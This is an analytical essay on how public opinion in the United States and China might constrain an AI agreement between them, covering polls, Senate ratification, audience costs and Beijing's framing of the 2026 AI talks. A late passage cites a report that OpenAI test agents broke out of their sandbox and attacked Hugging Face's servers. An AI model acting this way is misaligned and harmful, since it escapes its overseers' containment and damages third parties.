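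People can be optimistic about AI and still support regulating it. In spring 2023, a Beijing center led by Yi Zeng surveyed 566 people in China about an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. More than nine in ten supported an ethics, safety and governance framework for large models that serve the public, but far fewer supported a pause. The sample was small and may well have overrepresented people interested in AI.

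Neither result shows whether people in China trust the United States. Someone in Shanghai can be enthusiastic about AI partly because they expect it to make China less dependent on American technology. Optimism could also make an agreement harder to accept, because people who see little danger in AI see less to gain from limiting it. A Chinese citizen with the losses assumed for Ruth but only half her gain would have to put the chance of American compliance at 86 percent, instead of 75, to accept a limit without inspections. With inspections, the required chance would be 50 percent instead of 33.

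The China Pulse and CISS results suggest that an agreement would get a mixed reception in China. Most people in the China Pulse survey saw common interests with the United States in technological innovation. But most of CISS's respondents thought Washington was trying to contain China, so they might well reject a limit on AI that left the chip controls in place.

A useful Chinese poll would describe a limit that binds both countries equally, then ask whether people support it and whether they expect the United States to comply. The authorities might well allow these questions, because Xi Jinping has called for keeping AI under human control. For the same reason, respondents might see support as the safe answer, so their expectations about the United States would be more informative than how many of them support the limit.

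### How firm these opinions are

Most American voters do not treat AI as a priority, even if they think it could be catastrophic. In the poll that Jain describes, 6 percent of voters ranked AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought human extinction was likely but did not rank AI that high, and only about 2 percent both thought extinction was likely and ranked AI in their top two. So roughly one in 14 of those who expect extinction treats AI as a top issue, hardly more than among other voters.

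Many people also know little about the technology. A third could not say whether China or the United States was ahead, and Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found a gap between what people know about AI and what they think they know. In the Future of Life Institute survey, just under half could accurately assess AI's ability to deceive people. Those who scored high on the survey's knowledge test were more likely to consider the risks a good reason not to develop advanced AI, so a better-informed public would not necessarily be less worried. However, the institute wrote the test, and people who already shared its concerns may have found it easier.

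For Voice of the People's *Artificial Intelligence*, researchers showed respondents arguments for and against requiring AI programs to pass safety tests before general use. Very large majorities found the arguments in favor convincing, but smaller majorities also found four of the five opposing arguments convincing.

Party loyalty can change attitudes to AI within two years. In late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, confidence had fallen to 44 percent among Democrats and risen to 56 percent among Republicans, according to Rutgers, although majorities of both parties still wanted strict regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found the parties much less divided on AI than on most issues, and one of its scholars described the public as waiting to see what politicians do. In AP-NORC's September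 poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well.

The desire for caution is probably the firmest of these opinions. The share who think AI is moving too fast was almost the same in February and September 2026, and majorities of both parties give high priority to human control. Opinions about giving up the lead to China are much less settled. They vary with the wording of the question and can shift by 14 points after one argument. Opinions on a mutual limit may hardly exist yet, because neither government has proposed one in enough detail for voters to judge.

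## How far public opinion binds American leaders

Public distrust of China can stop an American president from making an AI agreement only if it puts political pressure on him. Voters can punish his party at the next election, Congress can refuse its consent, party activists can turn on his allies, or he can hold back because he expects blame later. All of these depend on salience, meaning how much people care about an issue when they vote or judge a leader. Both China and AI have low salience for most Americans.

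### Elections

Voters can punish a president for an agreement only if they know about it, care enough to change their votes and can choose a candidate who would do something different. They rarely care that much about foreign policy. In the Chicago Council's July 2026 poll, 37 percent of Americans said inflation and the cost of living mattered most to their midterm vote, and 19 percent each named government corruption and control of Congress. Only 2 percent named the war with Iran, which had begun that February (Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues, *Americans, Foreign Policy, and the 2026 Midterms*, 2026).

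AI is also a low priority for most voters. In one poll, only 6 percent ranked it among their top two issues. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 60 of every 1,000 voters rank AI that high, that 35 of them would dislike an agreement with China and 25 would like it, and that a fifth of each group would change their vote because of it. The president's party would lose seven votes and gain five, a net loss of 0.2 percentage points, which would decide only the closest races.

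Foreign policy can still lose a party votes if it raises prices. Smeltz and colleagues found that 86 percent of Americans thought the Iran war was bad for the cost of living, and 76 percent thought the same of tariffs on Chinese goods. Another trade war would affect prices this directly, but a limit on AI probably would not. Voters may therefore have more reason to punish a president for a quarrel with China than for an agreement with it.

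Trump also cannot run for president again, so any punishment from voters would fall on other Republicans. He hosted Xi less than six weeks before the midterm elections, which suggests he did not expect the visit to hurt his party much.

### Whether polls move legislators

In 2015, the political scientists Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo surveyed 87 current and former members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, about a hypothetical crisis. In the scenario, which is given in full in the study's *Supplementary Information*, gunmen had come through a tunnel from Lebanon, some had escaped back across the border, and the government was deciding whether to attack their bases. The security establishment was divided. One randomly chosen group read that more than 75 percent of voters favored an attack and that citizens were demonstrating for it, while the other group read that the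 public was just as strongly opposed.

*Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies* (Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo, 2019) found that members were more willing to attack when the public was in favor. With only 87 people in two groups, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect. A difference has to reach about 21 percentage points before sampling error becomes an unlikely explanation.

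About three-quarters of the respondents had left the Knesset and no longer answered to voters, so the study may understate how strongly serving members respond to public opinion. But the scenario made public opinion unusually obvious. Few legislators considering an AI agreement would see street demonstrations or a 75 percent majority on one side.

The members also expected a government that defied the public to suffer serious political consequences. The answer options may have biased the responses in that direction, because for each possible consequence, such as the fall of the government, one option was "unlikely" and the other three ran from "somewhat likely" to "extremely likely."

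*Atomic Responsiveness* describes a similar experiment with British parliamentarians and with British and American government employees in policy roles. Strong public support made them more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none. The effect was weaker when they considered retaliating for a nuclear attack. Perhaps opinion matters less to officials who already have a strong reason to act. If so, polls would most influence officials who were undecided about an AI agreement.

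Voters can also influence policy by choosing leaders who already agree with them. Tomz and colleagues tested this by asking Israelis and Americans to choose between imaginary parties or candidates whose policies and backgrounds varied at random. Security policy affected their choices about as much as economic or religious policy did, and far more than a candidate's gender, race or experience. But the Israeli respondents saw each party's security policy in a table and had to say which policies differed before they chose. In a real campaign, many voters never learn where the candidates stand on an AI agreement, so the experiment measures how much security policy could matter to voters who know the candidates' positions.

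### Congress and the legal form of an agreement

How much Congress can limit a president depends on the legal form of the agreement.

| Form | Whose approval it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, 2010 |
| Agreement that Congress approves by law | A majority in each house | Interim agreement on missiles with the Soviet Union, 1972 |
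| Executive agreement | The president's alone, if existing law allows it | Hotline between Washington and Moscow, 1963 |
| Informal dialogue or channel | The president's alone | AI dialogue with China, 2026 |

If all 100 senators vote, 34 can defeat a treaty, and those 34 may represent states with far less than a third of the country's population. The Senate had no vote on the AI dialogue or the incident channel.

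A president can't always make an agreement without Congress. A 1961 law requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any agreement that limits American armaments in a militarily significant way, and it might cover some limits on military AI. To enforce a limit on how American companies train their models, the president would probably also need new legislation, and most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) point out in *The Ratification Premium* that even agreements that aren't submitted for ratification may need majorities in Congress to carry them out.

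An agreement that avoids the Senate is also easier to abandon. President Obama's 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a political commitment that the Senate never approved, and Trump withdrew from it in 2018. Beijing could reasonably expect a later president to abandon an AI limit made the same way. American distrust of China might therefore weaken an agreement indirectly, by pushing a president toward a form that China has less reason to rely on.

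The public often pays little attention when the Senate votes on a treaty. In December 2010, just before senators approved New START, Pew found that most Americans supported it but that 83 percent had heard little or nothing about it. Nor does public support guarantee approval. Polls showed large majorities for banning nuclear tests in 1999, but that October the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48. Bower (2008) notes that observers considered this the worst foreign policy defeat of Bill Clinton's presidency. In both cases, senators' votes depended more on party and their own view of the treaty than on public opinion.

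### Why a dove pays more for a treaty

People often say that only Nixon could go to China, because his long record of anticommunism protected him from the charge of being soft. Kreps and colleagues think a more dovish president could have gone too, but at a higher political price. They explain why with a formal model of how the Senate approves an arms treaty. In the model, a politician values a given level of military spending at

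(1 − *m*) + *h* · *m* / (*m* + *f*)

where *m* is the share of American resources that goes to the military, *f* is the rival's share, and *h* is how hawkish the politician is. The first part is what remains for everything else. The second part is the influence abroad that military strength buys, which matters more to a hawk.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States spends 15 percent and its rival 10 percent. A treaty would cut these to 12 and 8 percent, but a rival that cheats stays at 10. Giving the hawk an *h* of 0.9 and the dove an *h* of 0.4 produces these values:

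| | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 1.39 | 1.42 | 1.37 |
| Dove | 1.09 | 1.12 | 1.10 |

A hawkish president gains from an agreement only if the rival complies, while a dovish one gains a little even if the rival cheats, because he wanted to spend less on the military anyway. A senator who cannot judge the rival's intentions can therefore infer from a hawk's signature that the president, who has better intelligence, expects the rival to comply. The senator learns nothing from a dove's signature, because a dove would sign in either case.

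A dovish president can get around this by winning the endorsement of a hawkish senator who knows the subject well. The president usually has to offer a concession in return, such as more spending on weapons that the treaty doesn't cover. Other senators may know about the deal and still believe the endorsement, provided the endorser is too hawkish to support a dangerous treaty in exchange for that concession. Kreps and colleagues call the concession a "ratification premium."

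The study compares two pairs of presidents. Nixon and George W. Bush easily won approval for their arms agreements. Jimmy Carter nearly secured ratification of the second Strategic Arms Limitation Talks treaty, SALT II, in exchange for higher defense spending, but a series of crises changed how senators saw the Soviet Union. Obama won approval for New START by agreeing to a major modernization of the nuclear arsenal. Two pairs are not much evidence, and the treaties differed in other ways. Bush's treaty was only a few hundred words long and had no inspections of its own, so there was less in it to oppose.

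In the survey experiments reported in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) also found that hawks are better placed at home than doves to start a reconciliation with an enemy. Respondents had more confidence in a reconciliation when a hawk pursued it, and the hawk's advantage remained even when the effort failed. That last result matters for an AI agreement because the president who signs one can't be sure that China will keep it. But Kreps and colleagues note that historical studies have not always found that hawks make more peace. Hawks may be less inclined to want an agreement, even if they are freer to make one.

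On AI, the equivalent of a dove is a president who wants to restrict American AI companies whatever China does. If that president signed an AI agreement with China, senators would learn little about China from it. They would learn more if Trump signed one, because he opposes global regulation of AI, unless they suspected that he had agreed to it to get a trade deal.

A Democratic president might have to agree to more spending on military AI or tighter controls on chip exports to get the Senate to ratify an agreement. But most people in China already think Washington is trying to contain their country, so those concessions could make the agreement harder for Beijing to accept.

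### Party activists

Activists vote in primaries and give money, so they can deny an ambitious politician the party's nomination. They can constrain a leader only if they care more about the issue than about the leader, and it is not clear that Trump's supporters do on China. In July 2026, 63 percent of MAGA Republicans favored limiting China's power. Those who did made up about 38 percent of all Republicans, yet 71 percent of all Republicans trusted Trump to make good decisions about China.

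Trump will not face another primary, but Republican senators and the candidates who hope to succeed him will. Voters in both parties have warmed to China, but they remain far apart. In Kafura's survey, Republicans gave it an average of 31 out of 100 in 2026, up from 20 in 2024, while Democrats gave it 45. A Republican senator voting on a treaty that would outlast Trump's presidency therefore has reason to worry about Republican voters' views of China.

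However, someone who wants to limit China's power could support an AI agreement because it would hold back Chinese AI as well as American AI. Activists would probably judge the agreement largely by who proposed it and how that person described it.

### Blame, and misjudging the public

Leaders also worry about opinions that voters do not hold yet, which the political scientist V. O. Key called latent opinion. A president might ignore what Americans think of an AI agreement today but worry about what they would think if China secretly broke it and took the lead. Since so few Americans have much trust in Beijing, many would readily blame the president for trusting it. If the agreement worked, nobody could point to the disaster it had prevented. A cautious president might therefore reject an agreement that a majority would support in a poll.

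Distrust probably matters most in this way, because it does not require anyone to be thinking about the issue now. Inspections would weaken this effect by making undetected cheating less likely and by giving the president a defense if cheating occurred.

Leaders can badly misjudge latent opinion. The Clinton administration decided to withdraw from Somalia in 1993 after 18 American soldiers died in the "Black Hawk Down" battle in Mogadishu. The scholar Cori Dauber found that officials made this decision because they expected the public to turn against the mission, although polls at the time showed Americans were more willing to continue than the White House thought.

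Surveys suggest that American leaders often misjudge public opinion on foreign policy. Since 2004, the Chicago Council has asked foreign policy leaders to estimate what share of Americans hold particular views. Researchers compared the answers of 4,852 leaders on 24 questions with the council's polls of the public. The leaders' estimates barely correlated with the poll results (0.06), while in studies of domestic issues the correlation ranges from 0.58 to 0.97. On average, 80 percent of leaders underestimated support for policies that involve the United States more in the world, and 93 percent overestimated support for policies that involve it less.

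In one test, American leaders were worse than the public at guessing public opinion. In 2018, leaders and ordinary Americans read about an invasion in Africa. A random half of each group read that NATO supported American military action against the invader, and the rest read that NATO opposed it. NATO's support raised public approval of the action by 19 percentage points, but the leaders expected it to add only 4. The leaders underestimated public support by about 15 points more than ordinary Americans did. Serving in government or in elected office did not make them consistently more accurate.

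The leaders who misjudged public opinion the most tended to be those who thought the public was isolationist. Officials who believe this might well assume that Americans would reject an AI agreement with China, but they might also assume that Americans would welcome one less dispute abroad. The surveys don't show which assumption is more likely, but they do show that the opinion a leader fears may differ a good deal from what pollsters measure. A legislator who responds to public opinion, as the Knesset members did, could be wrong about what most people want.

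### When voters follow their leaders

Leaders also influence public opinion through elite cues, which are signals from a trusted leader or party that people use to form their own opinions. If Trump's supporters would change their minds about an agreement once he endorsed it, polls taken before his endorsement are a poor measure of how much they limit him.

Guisinger and Saunders (2016), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, ran nine survey experiments on issues including the rise of China, climate change and the use of force. They expected that facts and expert advice would persuade people where the parties were not far apart, and that on polarized issues people would listen only to their own side. The results ranged from issues where any message could shift opinion, even one from experts linked to the other party, to issues where only messages attributed to a party made a difference.

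AI is closer to the first kind of issue for now, because majorities in both parties want it to develop more slowly. Scientists or retired generals might therefore win over voters from either party for an AI agreement. That could change quickly if one party's leaders backed the agreement and the other's attacked it.

A larger experiment, in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), tested the effects of party leaders' positions and 48 persuasive messages across 24 policy issues. Learning Trump's or Joe Biden's position influenced that leader's own partisans, often more than arguments and evidence did. But it did not make them less receptive to arguments against that position. Trump's endorsement could raise Republican support for an AI agreement, but a Republican rival could lower it again by warning that China would cheat.

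Americans can quickly stop seeing a country as their main enemy, as polls on North Korea show. In February 2018, 51 percent of Americans told Gallup that North Korea was the United States' greatest enemy. A year later, after Trump had met Kim Jong Un in Singapore, 14 percent did. North Korea had also stopped testing long-range missiles, so Trump's change of tone cannot explain the whole drop. But it had kept its nuclear weapons, which suggests that the public's fear had little to do with how much damage the country could do. The Beijing summit may have had a similar but smaller effect on Republicans' views of China, though not enough to win over most MAGA Republicans.

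Cues from the president also affect Senate votes. When a Republican president proposes an agreement, many Republican voters may follow him, and most Democrats already favor cooperation with China. When a Democrat proposes it, Republican voters have no such cue, and their senators gain politically from denying the president a victory. Only 13 Republicans voted for President Obama's New START treaty, which passed 71 to 26.

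### What the 2026 summits test

Distrust of China does not seem to limit American leaders tightly. In 2026, Trump met Xi three times and agreed to an AI dialogue and an incident channel, although most Americans had an unfavorable opinion of China. This is good evidence that a hostile public does not rule out all agreements on AI.

It is weak evidence on anything more ambitious, because Trump was not really defying the public. Most Americans disliked China but also favored cooperating and engaging with it. MAGA Republicans, who most clearly disagreed with the direction of his policy, were also his most loyal supporters.

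The steps also committed the United States to little. Neither the dialogue nor the channel limits what American companies can build, and Trump could end both without anyone's approval. Opponents had no vote in Congress to organize around and could not point to any sacrifice. A better test of whether public opinion binds leaders would be a step that gave China something valuable and that most Americans said they opposed.

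### Chip controls as a costlier case

Selling advanced AI chips to China comes closer to that test. In the Chicago Council's 2025 survey, 68 percent of Americans wanted to ban sales of sensitive technology to China. That October, the Senate passed a defense bill that included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies offer their most advanced products to American buyers before selling them to China. The White House and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, opposed the provision, and negotiators left it out of the final bill in December.

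The same month, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill that would let Congress block such sales, much as it can block arms exports.

So public opposition did not prevent a step with real drawbacks. But the poll question did not mention the H200, and few voters follow export licenses, so Trump may have risked little by ignoring public opinion. The resistance came mainly from legislators in both parties who specialize in security, and it is hard to say how much they were responding to voters rather than using their own judgment. In the model by Kreps and colleagues, a treaty needs the endorsement of such specialists.

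The dispute also shows why a president who can get his way on chips might fail with a treaty. Trump could keep the sales going as long as Congress did nothing, but he would need the votes of 67 senators to ratify a limit on AI, and delay would help his opponents. If Beijing demanded looser chip controls in return for accepting a limit, as many people in China would probably want, senators who might have accepted the limit by itself would oppose the agreement.

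The Cold War is the best guide to how the public might respond to a costly agreement with a distrusted rival. In the late 1970s, large majorities of Americans told pollsters they favored a new agreement with Moscow to limit nuclear weapons, although many doubted that the Soviet Union would keep it. That support was not enough to save the resulting treaty, SALT II, which President Carter asked the Senate to set aside after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. In May 1982, when few Americans had a favorable opinion of the Soviet Union, 72 percent supported a freeze on nuclear weapons in a New York Times/CBS News poll. Most opposed a freeze, however, if it would leave the Soviet Union stronger or if either side could cheat without detection.

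## How far public opinion binds Chinese leaders

Chinese voters cannot remove Xi Jinping for signing an AI agreement with the United States. Chinese leaders still have reasons to care what the public thinks, but they have far more power than an American president to change public opinion. Beijing probably has plenty of room to sign an AI agreement despite public hostility, as long as the agreement does not look like a surrender to American pressure.

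### Why a party without elections pays attention

Protest is the most obvious reason Chinese leaders might heed public opinion. In late November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities demonstrated against COVID-19 lockdowns, and some called for Xi to resign. The government dropped most of the restrictions within two weeks. The lockdowns were also hurting the economy and failing to contain the virus, so the protests may only have hastened the decision.

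The party finds it awkward to suppress protests against foreign countries because it can't easily accuse people of disloyalty for defending China. It claims to have ended a "century of humiliation" by foreign powers, and a leader who appears to give in to one weakens that claim. Party leaders also know that such anger can turn against the government, as it did in May 1919, when students protested against the Chinese government's weakness after the Versailles peace conference gave Japan control of German concessions in Shandong. Some of the movement's leaders founded the Communist Party two years later.

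Rivals can use a leader's softness toward foreigners against him. Hu Yaobang lost his post as the party's general secretary in January 1987, mainly because his colleagues thought he had been too lenient with student protesters and liberal intellectuals. They also criticized him for inviting 3,000 young Japanese to visit China. Xi has less to fear from rivals, since he has purged many senior officials and ended the limit on presidential terms. But he has taken personal charge of relations with Trump, so he would find it hard to blame anyone else for an agreement that went wrong.

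### How the party shapes opinion

In a 2013 study of Chinese social media, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors left up a great deal of criticism of officials but deleted posts that might bring people onto the streets. Censors can also steer discussion in one direction. In April 2025, as American tariffs climbed past 100 percent, the social media platform Weibo blocked many searches about the tariffs, while the state broadcaster used a hashtag to mock the United States for its egg shortage.

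State media sometimes play up a foreign crisis that they could have ignored. In *Authoritarian Propaganda Campaigns on Foreign Affairs*, Andrew Chubb and Frances Yaping Wang consider several possible motives, such as mobilizing supporters, pacifying the public and sending a signal abroad. They argue that these motives are complementary, though scholars have often treated them as competing explanations. A campaign against American chip controls, for instance, could both rally people behind China's own chip industry and warn Washington not to go further.

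The authorities also decide which protests to allow. They let students demonstrate outside the US embassy in Beijing after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In 2001, they stopped students from protesting after a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided, killing the fighter's pilot.

### Constraint or bargaining tool

Chinese officials often tell foreign governments that popular nationalism limits how far they can compromise, according to Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific*. Scholars disagree about how seriously to take this claim.

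Those who believe public opinion binds Chinese leaders can point to uncompromising answers on territory. In September 2024, the Carter Center and Emory University asked what China should do about its disputed border with India. *Sovereignty, Security, & U.S.-China Relations* (Zeller, Sexton and colleagues, 2025) reports that 80 percent of respondents wanted to hold the border even at the risk of conflict, and 20 percent wanted to negotiate and compromise. A leader who gave up land would have to justify it to that majority. But the question had no middle option, and the following month Beijing reached an agreement with India to ease tensions at the border.

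Skeptics reply that the party has largely created the public opinion it cites as a constraint, through schools, films and news coverage. The swing in Chinese views of who caused the war in Ukraine suggests that the party can also change opinion quickly. On this view, an official who says "our people would never accept that" is mostly trying to get a better deal.

The bargaining tactic only works, however, if public anger is at least somewhat dangerous to the government. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that foreign governments can learn from Beijing's decision to allow protests because protests are risky and hard to repress. Allowing them shows that backing down would hurt Beijing at home, while stopping them shows that it wants to keep its options open. If the party could turn the anger off without risk or difficulty, foreign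 governments would learn nothing from either choice.

*Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling* (Chubb 2026) extends this argument to public anger that does not lead to street protests. In 2012, China and the Philippines confronted each other at Scarborough Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea. Chubb concludes that a wave of online nationalism helped China seize the shoal and deter the Philippines from resisting. The anger drew attention to China's threats, and the Chinese government's visible efforts to manage it reassured Manila that China would carry out those threats only if the Philippines resisted.

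The party can lose some control over public opinion after stirring it up. *Harnessing the Masses*, a dissertation on international conflict and Chinese opinion, finds that popular nationalism during the 2012 dispute with Japan over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan calls the Senkakus, reduced imports and direct investment from Japan. That made nationalism useful for punishing Japan, but the lost trade and investment presumably hurt China too. The dissertation also warns against exaggerating the state's influence over opinion. Citizens weigh the costs of a conflict for themselves, so their support for a hard line can shrink, which gives leaders a reason to back down.

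### What backing down costs

An "audience cost" is the support a leader loses at home by backing down from a public commitment. Political scientists developed the idea mainly to explain democracies, but several experiments have found a similar effect in China.

An example with invented numbers shows how these experiments work. Suppose one random group reads that China stayed out of a dispute, and 55 percent approve of how the government handled it. A second group reads that China threatened force and then did nothing, and 43 percent approve. The 12-point difference is the audience cost. A third group reads that China dropped its threat to accept United Nations mediation, and 51 percent approve. That explanation reduces the audience cost by 8 points, to 4.

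Li and Chen (2018) ran such experiments on 5,375 Chinese adults. They found that empty threats and broken commitments both led to substantial disapproval, because people worried about damage to China's international reputation. Interviews and other qualitative evidence suggested that citizens have several ways to make their disapproval known.

A government can avoid much of this disapproval by keeping its threats vague. In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe report two experiments on China's territorial and maritime disputes. One used a hypothetical crisis, and the other selectively reminded people of recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of bluster, or vague threats that came to nothing. Approval also rose when the government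 justified restraint by promising future success, or reminded people of past injustice by foreign powers.

These results fit the way Chinese officials often talk. A warning of "all necessary measures" sounds tough to the public but does not commit Beijing to any specific action. Foreign governments that treat every such warning as a binding promise will overestimate how much Chinese leaders have limited their own options.

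Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, tested how leaders could justify a retreat. Their 2015 experiment in China described a hypothetical conflict with Japan and compared approval of a leader who simply made concessions with approval of one who also gave a reason or chose a substitute for force. Four approaches raised approval:

- threatening economic sanctions instead of using force
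- saying that China is by identity a peaceful country
- pointing out that a conflict would harm China's development
- accepting mediation by the United Nations

Approval fell below the starting level in only one case, when the leader backed down after American military threats. The drop was especially large among nationalists and hawks. Quek and Johnston conclude that if public opinion does constrain Chinese leaders, American threats may make it harder for them to back down.

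*To war or not to war* reports a December 2021 experiment in Japan that makes the UN result more convincing. The experiment tested ways for Tokyo to justify not fighting back after losing territory to China. Asking the UN to intervene and suing Beijing in an international court worked best, while citing the economic cost of a conflict did not help. The economic argument may therefore work better in China, where the party has long treated development as a central goal, but a neutral third party seems to help in both countries.

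These results come from surveys that asked people about their own government, and many Chinese respondents hide their opinions on that subject. If everyone overstates their approval by the same amount, the differences between groups are still accurate. But if many people say they approve of whatever the government does, the experiments will understate how much public approval leaders lose by backing down. Respondents may also have approved of "peaceful identity" because they recognized it as the official line. That matters less for predicting a real crisis, since the party would make sure everyone heard the official line then too.

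### Whether the public was growing more nationalist

In *Is Chinese Nationalism Rising?*, Alastair Iain Johnston used surveys of Beijing residents from 1998 to 2015 and found that most measures of nationalism had declined since about 2009. He also found that older people were more nationalist than younger ones. Many commentators assume instead that Chinese nationalism has been rising for decades and that young people are leading it. The surveys covered only the capital, so opinion elsewhere could have moved differently.

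Weiss replied in *How Hawkish Is the Chinese Public?* (2019) that pride in being Chinese is a poor guide to what people want their government to do. Her five surveys of citizens, internet users and elites found that opinion leaned toward hawkish policies. Younger people may have been more hawkish than their elders, though perhaps not more nationalist. So Johnston could be right about nationalism even if pressure for tough policies was strong. Davies, Edney and Wang (2022), in *Modelling Chinese Youth Support for Military Intervention in the Diaoyu/Senkaku Islands*, also treat nationalism as one of many possible reasons for supporting force.

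Research since then hasn't found a steady rise in hawkishness. *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War* reports experiments with 4,008 people in June 2022 and 3,193 in June 2023. Thinking about the invasion modestly increased support for using force, including against Taiwan. According to Zeller and colleagues, American opposition to Russia tempered that effect. This is consistent with the finding that American threats backfire, because seeing Russia face consequences for its war is different from seeing one's own leader yield to Washington. CSIS's *Public Opinion in China* also cites research by Pan and Yiqing Xu showing that many people in China are very patriotic but very few support war to achieve patriotic goals.

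In the 2024 survey by Zeller and colleagues, answers depended heavily on the question. Fifty-five percent agreed that China should not use force against Taiwan under any circumstances. But when asked how long China should be patient before using force, 82 percent chose a time limit and only 18 percent said that no military action was needed. At least 37 percent must therefore have both ruled out force and set a deadline for it. With opinion this inconsistent, the party could probably find support for either patience or pressure.

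More recent evidence shows less friendly views of the United States. The share of Chinese respondents who saw it as a threat rose during 2025. Zeller, Sexton and Liu (2026), in *Chinese Public Expect to be Treated as Equals in Trade*, found that if the trade war continued, 66 percent would support restricting exports of goods such as rare earths and 52 percent would support limiting American companies' access to the Chinese market. But only 9 percent expected the two countries to reach no compromise.

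### How Beijing has presented the AI talks

Chinese officials have presented the 2026 AI talks as a meeting of equals. On September 28, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the AI dialogue integral to a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity," according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The Chinese word for reciprocity, *duideng*, also suggests equal standing. The White House's account of the May summit had mentioned fairness and reciprocity but not respect. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, Liu, of the Council on Foreign Relations, compares the two governments' accounts and concludes that Washington emphasized deals while Beijing emphasized status and rules of conduct.

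A reporter had suggested to Guo that the dialogue was closer to the model Washington advocates and asked whether China had changed its position, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). Guo replied that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI. Xinhua reported only that someone had asked whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI globally, leaving out the suggestion about the American model. Both reports are in English, so they are better evidence of the image Beijing wants abroad than of what people in China read.

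Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the Shenzhen summit is a better guide to the domestic message. In it, Xi calls for keeping AI under human control right after praising cooperation on drugs, illegal migration and telephone fraud. This makes AI safety sound like another shared problem and human control sound like Xi's own idea. The account does not mention the understanding on military AI that AsiaOne reported Bessent describing on American television. It also has Trump talking about "super intelligence," while Xi uses only "artificial intelligence."

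Officials also avoided stirring up anger before the summit. On November 16, a reporter asked whether an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries would affect the leaders' meeting. Spokesperson Mao Ning replied that AI belongs to all humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive groups, according to the Chinese news outlet Jiemian. She was clearly complaining about containment, but she made no threat that Beijing would later have had to carry out or drop. If Weiss's argument about protests also applies to official language, this restraint was a sign that Beijing wanted to keep its options open.

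### Which AI agreements would look like submission

No published experiment seems to have asked people in China how they would judge their government for making an AI agreement with the United States, so predictions about their reaction rely on research about island and trade disputes. Beijing may find it easier to compromise on AI than on islands, because a limit on computing power gives up no territory. But most people in China already believe that the United States wants to hold back their country's development, and they could easily see such a limit as proof of that.

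Beijing could present an incident channel as a way to make Washington warn China when American AI goes wrong. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary published on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), gives two examples from this year. In one, OpenAI's test agents broke out of their sandbox and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, another American company. In the other, according to a CNN report it cites, an AI chatbot wrongly told US military analysts that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst realized the mistake. Neither government has publicly connected the ship to the channel, but the story would be a persuasive argument for one in China.

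The channel would look much worse if Washington alone decided which incidents to report. Huxiu's commentary compares such a channel to a rope that the other side could pull at any time. Xinhua announced that both sides had agreed to establish a channel, so the commentary goes too far when it argues that Beijing had accepted only the dialogue. Still, its argument helps explain why Chinese commentators want both countries to decide together what counts as a serious incident.

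Beijing could describe mutual testing as two leading AI powers comparing their methods. Chinese coverage has already used similar language. *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026), from the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网), described Bessent's proposal to compare testing methods as an "exchange" of standards. Such an exchange does not require either country to let the other examine its models.

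Actual tests of each other's models would be more sensitive. In September, American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of using the answers of American models to train their own, and Beijing called the accusations baseless. If American officials tested only Chinese models, people in China could see it as a search for evidence to support those accusations. Mutual tests would be easier to defend. Several Chinese companies publish their models, so Americans can already test them, while Chinese experts cannot examine the leading American models as closely. Beijing could therefore say that mutual tests had gained it access, but Washington might refuse them for the same reason.

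Inspections are the part of a verified limit on AI most likely to cause resentment in China. In 1993, the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After the ship had spent weeks at sea, China agreed to an inspection in Saudi Arabia, with American experts present. The inspectors found none, but the United States refused to apologize, and the case is still a well-known grievance in China. Yet China has accepted regular international inspections of its chemical plants since it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. An international body carries out those inspections, which apply to every member, including the United States.

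Beijing could most easily defend an AI limit that followed that model, with the same rules for both countries and inspectors from an international body. This would fit China's position that the UN should be the main channel, and Quek and Johnston found that UN mediation makes concessions more acceptable. Beijing could also call the limit a responsible step by a peaceful country, or say that an uncontrolled race would harm China's development.

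The same limit would look like submission if Beijing accepted it soon after Washington threatened new chip controls or tariffs. Quek and Johnston tested military threats, so the public's reaction to economic threats might be milder, but Chinese support for retaliation in a trade war suggests it would still be hostile. A lower limit for China, or one that left the existing chip controls in place, would also be hard to defend at home. American officials who want a limit would therefore do better to offer something in public and keep any threats private.

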